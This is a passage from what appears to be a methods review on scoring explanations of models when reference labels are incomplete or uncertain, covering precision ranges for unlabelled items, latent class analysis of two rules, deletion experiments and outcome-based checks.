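The formula cannot recover a defect count from zero, whatever error rates are assumed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The paper also notes that the error rates must describe the same unit as the score. This rules out the published sepsis figures, which count patients.

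If a few expert judgements exist, they can narrow the range. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use them to set limits on an AI judge's error rates and then estimate everything together. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent, or 30 per cent when they treated easy and hard cases separately. Limits that are too tight introduce bias. These studies all concern AI judges of answers, and the methods are untested on explanations.

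### Scoring gaps as unknown

Most databases record what curators found but not what they left unexamined. Suppose an explanation lists ten positions in a protein. Curators have annotated four as functional, tested one and found no function, and made no entry for the other five. Counting the five missing entries as negatives gives a precision of 4/10, or 0.4. Leaving them out gives 4/5, or 0.8, but this assumes that unexamined positions are like the examined ones, which is doubtful when curators choose what to examine. It is safest to report the range from 0.4 to 0.9, which covers every possible result for the five positions.

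Checking a few of the unlabelled positions narrows the range of possible precision considerably. If a share q of them is functional, the precision is (4 + 5q)/10. For helices, Jedryszek and colleagues used a program to measure this share and found that 90 per cent of the apparent false positives were real helices. A q of 0.9 would put the precision at 0.85. Where no program exists, the evaluator needs recorded negatives, which many databases lack, because without them the upper limit on precision is always 1.

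The effect of missing labels depends on the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, deleted half of the labels for a concept at random and checked whether each of 18 scores changed. F1 and intersection over union did. They consider this a strength, because a description that covers only half of what a neuron detects should score worse. But it is a drawback when the database is incomplete, because a feature that matches a concept perfectly gets an F1 of only 0.67 if half of the true labels are missing. No study of explanations seems to report the range of scores possible given the unknown labels, although calculating it requires only counting.

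### Two rules and no answer key

A second rule can fill some of the gaps in the first, provided their errors are independent. In this example, there are two groups of 1,000 items, with 100 items that matter in the first group and 300 in the second. Rule A marks 60 per cent of the items that matter and 5 per cent of the others. Rule B marks 80 per cent and 2 per cent, respectively. The last two columns show the results if B is a copy of A.

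| Items marked by | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1, B copied | Group 2, B copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules | 49 | 145 | 105 | 215 |
| A only | 56 | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 49 | 109 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 846 | 676 | 895 | 785 |

In the first group, both independent rules mark 49 items, and 48 of these truly matter, compared with 57 per cent of the items that A marks. Of the 846 items that neither rule marks, about 8 matter. An evaluator could treat the 49 items as positive, the 846 as negative and the 105 disputed items as unknown. The explainer under test should not help to form this consensus. *Investigation of the performance of serological assays used for Lyme disease testing* used agreement between tests to decide which specimens were positive, then judged the same tests against those decisions, and acknowledges that this may have distorted the results.

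An evaluator normally sees only the counts, not the error rates. Latent class analysis works backwards from one to the other. Hui and Walter introduced it in 1980 for medical tests without a perfect standard, treating the true condition as a hidden variable. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* gives the equation for the cases that test positive twice. In the terms used here, with p as the share of items that matter, it is:

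share marked by both = h₁h₂p + f₁f₂(1 − p)

The other three rows of the table have similar equations. The four proportions in each group must add up to 1, so only three are independent, and two groups provide six. There are also six unknowns, which are h and f for each rule and p for each group. The evaluator can therefore solve for all six by assuming that the rules do better than chance.

The method rests on three assumptions:

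- The share of items that matter differs between the groups. Otherwise the second group adds no information.
- Each rule has the same error rates in both groups. Splitting molecules by their number of rings would violate this for the skin allergy alerts, which did especially badly on molecules with two or more rings.
- The rules are conditionally independent. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains this as follows: once the true status is known, the result of one test tells you nothing more about the result of the other.

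The last two columns show what happens when copying breaks the third assumption. The rules never disagree, and the only sensible solution to the equations is that both rules are perfect and that 10.5 and 21.5 per cent of the items matter. In fact, 10 and 30 per cent matter, and the rule misses two fifths of what matters. The fit is exact, so the analysis gives no sign of the error.

Partial copying is more common and harder to spot. Two clinical checklists may rest on the same trial, and a language model's criteria may come from the textbooks behind both. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring such links between tests can bias estimates of both accuracy and prevalence, and says analysts should ideally specify the links in advance from knowledge of how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic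 assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* did this for two blood tests that measure the same biological process, by adding terms that allow their errors to be correlated. For written rules, the equivalent knowledge is who wrote them and from which evidence.

If the assumptions hold, the estimated h and f can replace the guesses in the range calculation. The explainer should not serve as one of the "tests", because that would assume the model follows the rule. The method is established in human and veterinary medicine, but there seems to be no published use of it for scoring explanations.

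### Changing the input or the model

Detecting an explanation's errors about the model requires an experiment on the model. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which examines predictions about clinical trials, deletes the passages that an explanation cites and measures how much the prediction changes. It then repeats the test with the same number of random passages of the same length. An explanation passes only if deleting its cited passages changes the prediction more than deleting the random ones.

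The same experiment can test a rule before anyone uses it as a reference. In the hospital example, the evaluator would set a feverish patient's temperature to normal and compare the change in the model's score with the change from altering other readings by a similar amount. If the signs in the protocol matter for only some patients, the evaluator can restrict the rule-based scoring to those patients. The test can still miss evidence the model uses if other readings provide the same information.

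To detect explainers that merely reproduce the rule, the evaluator retrains the hospital model without temperature and heart rate and runs the explainer again. If the explainer reflects what the model uses, its agreement with the protocol should drop sharply.

Transparent models make the experiment unnecessary, but *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) points out that researchers developed explainers for opaque models, and success on a simple model may not carry over.

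These experiments can be expensive, but they need not cover every case, because prediction-powered inference works with any trusted measurement, not only expert opinion. An evaluator could run deletion tests on 50 random explanations, record the share of listed items that the model used, and use the results to correct the other rule-based scores. The corrected scores would then reflect whether explanations match what the model used, rather than whether they are true of the world.

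### Testing the rule against outcomes

An evaluator can use outcomes instead of expert opinion to check whether a rule is right. Kaukonen and colleagues checked sepsis rules against death records, and Alves and colleagues checked chemical alerts against laboratory measurements. Both studies tested rules rather than explanations, but an evaluator can use such results to choose a reference or set limits on its errors.

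Whether a patient's outcome is recorded must not depend on the rule. Suppose 100 patients are infected and 60 of them meet the protocol. Doctors order a blood culture for all 60, but for only 10 of the other 40. If every culture detects the infection, only 70 infections will be recorded, and the protocol will seem to catch 86 per cent of infections instead of 60 per cent. Taking cultures from a random sample of the patients who don't meet the protocol would fix this.

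A rule that predicts outcomes well may still contain useless criteria. The evaluator can find them by fitting a simple model to the outcomes using all the criteria, then refitting it with one criterion left out at a time. If removing a criterion makes no difference to the fit, it is either irrelevant or redundant, and there is little reason to lower an explanation's score for omitting it. Testing criteria this way needs far more cases than testing the whole rule, because each criterion may affect only a few patients.
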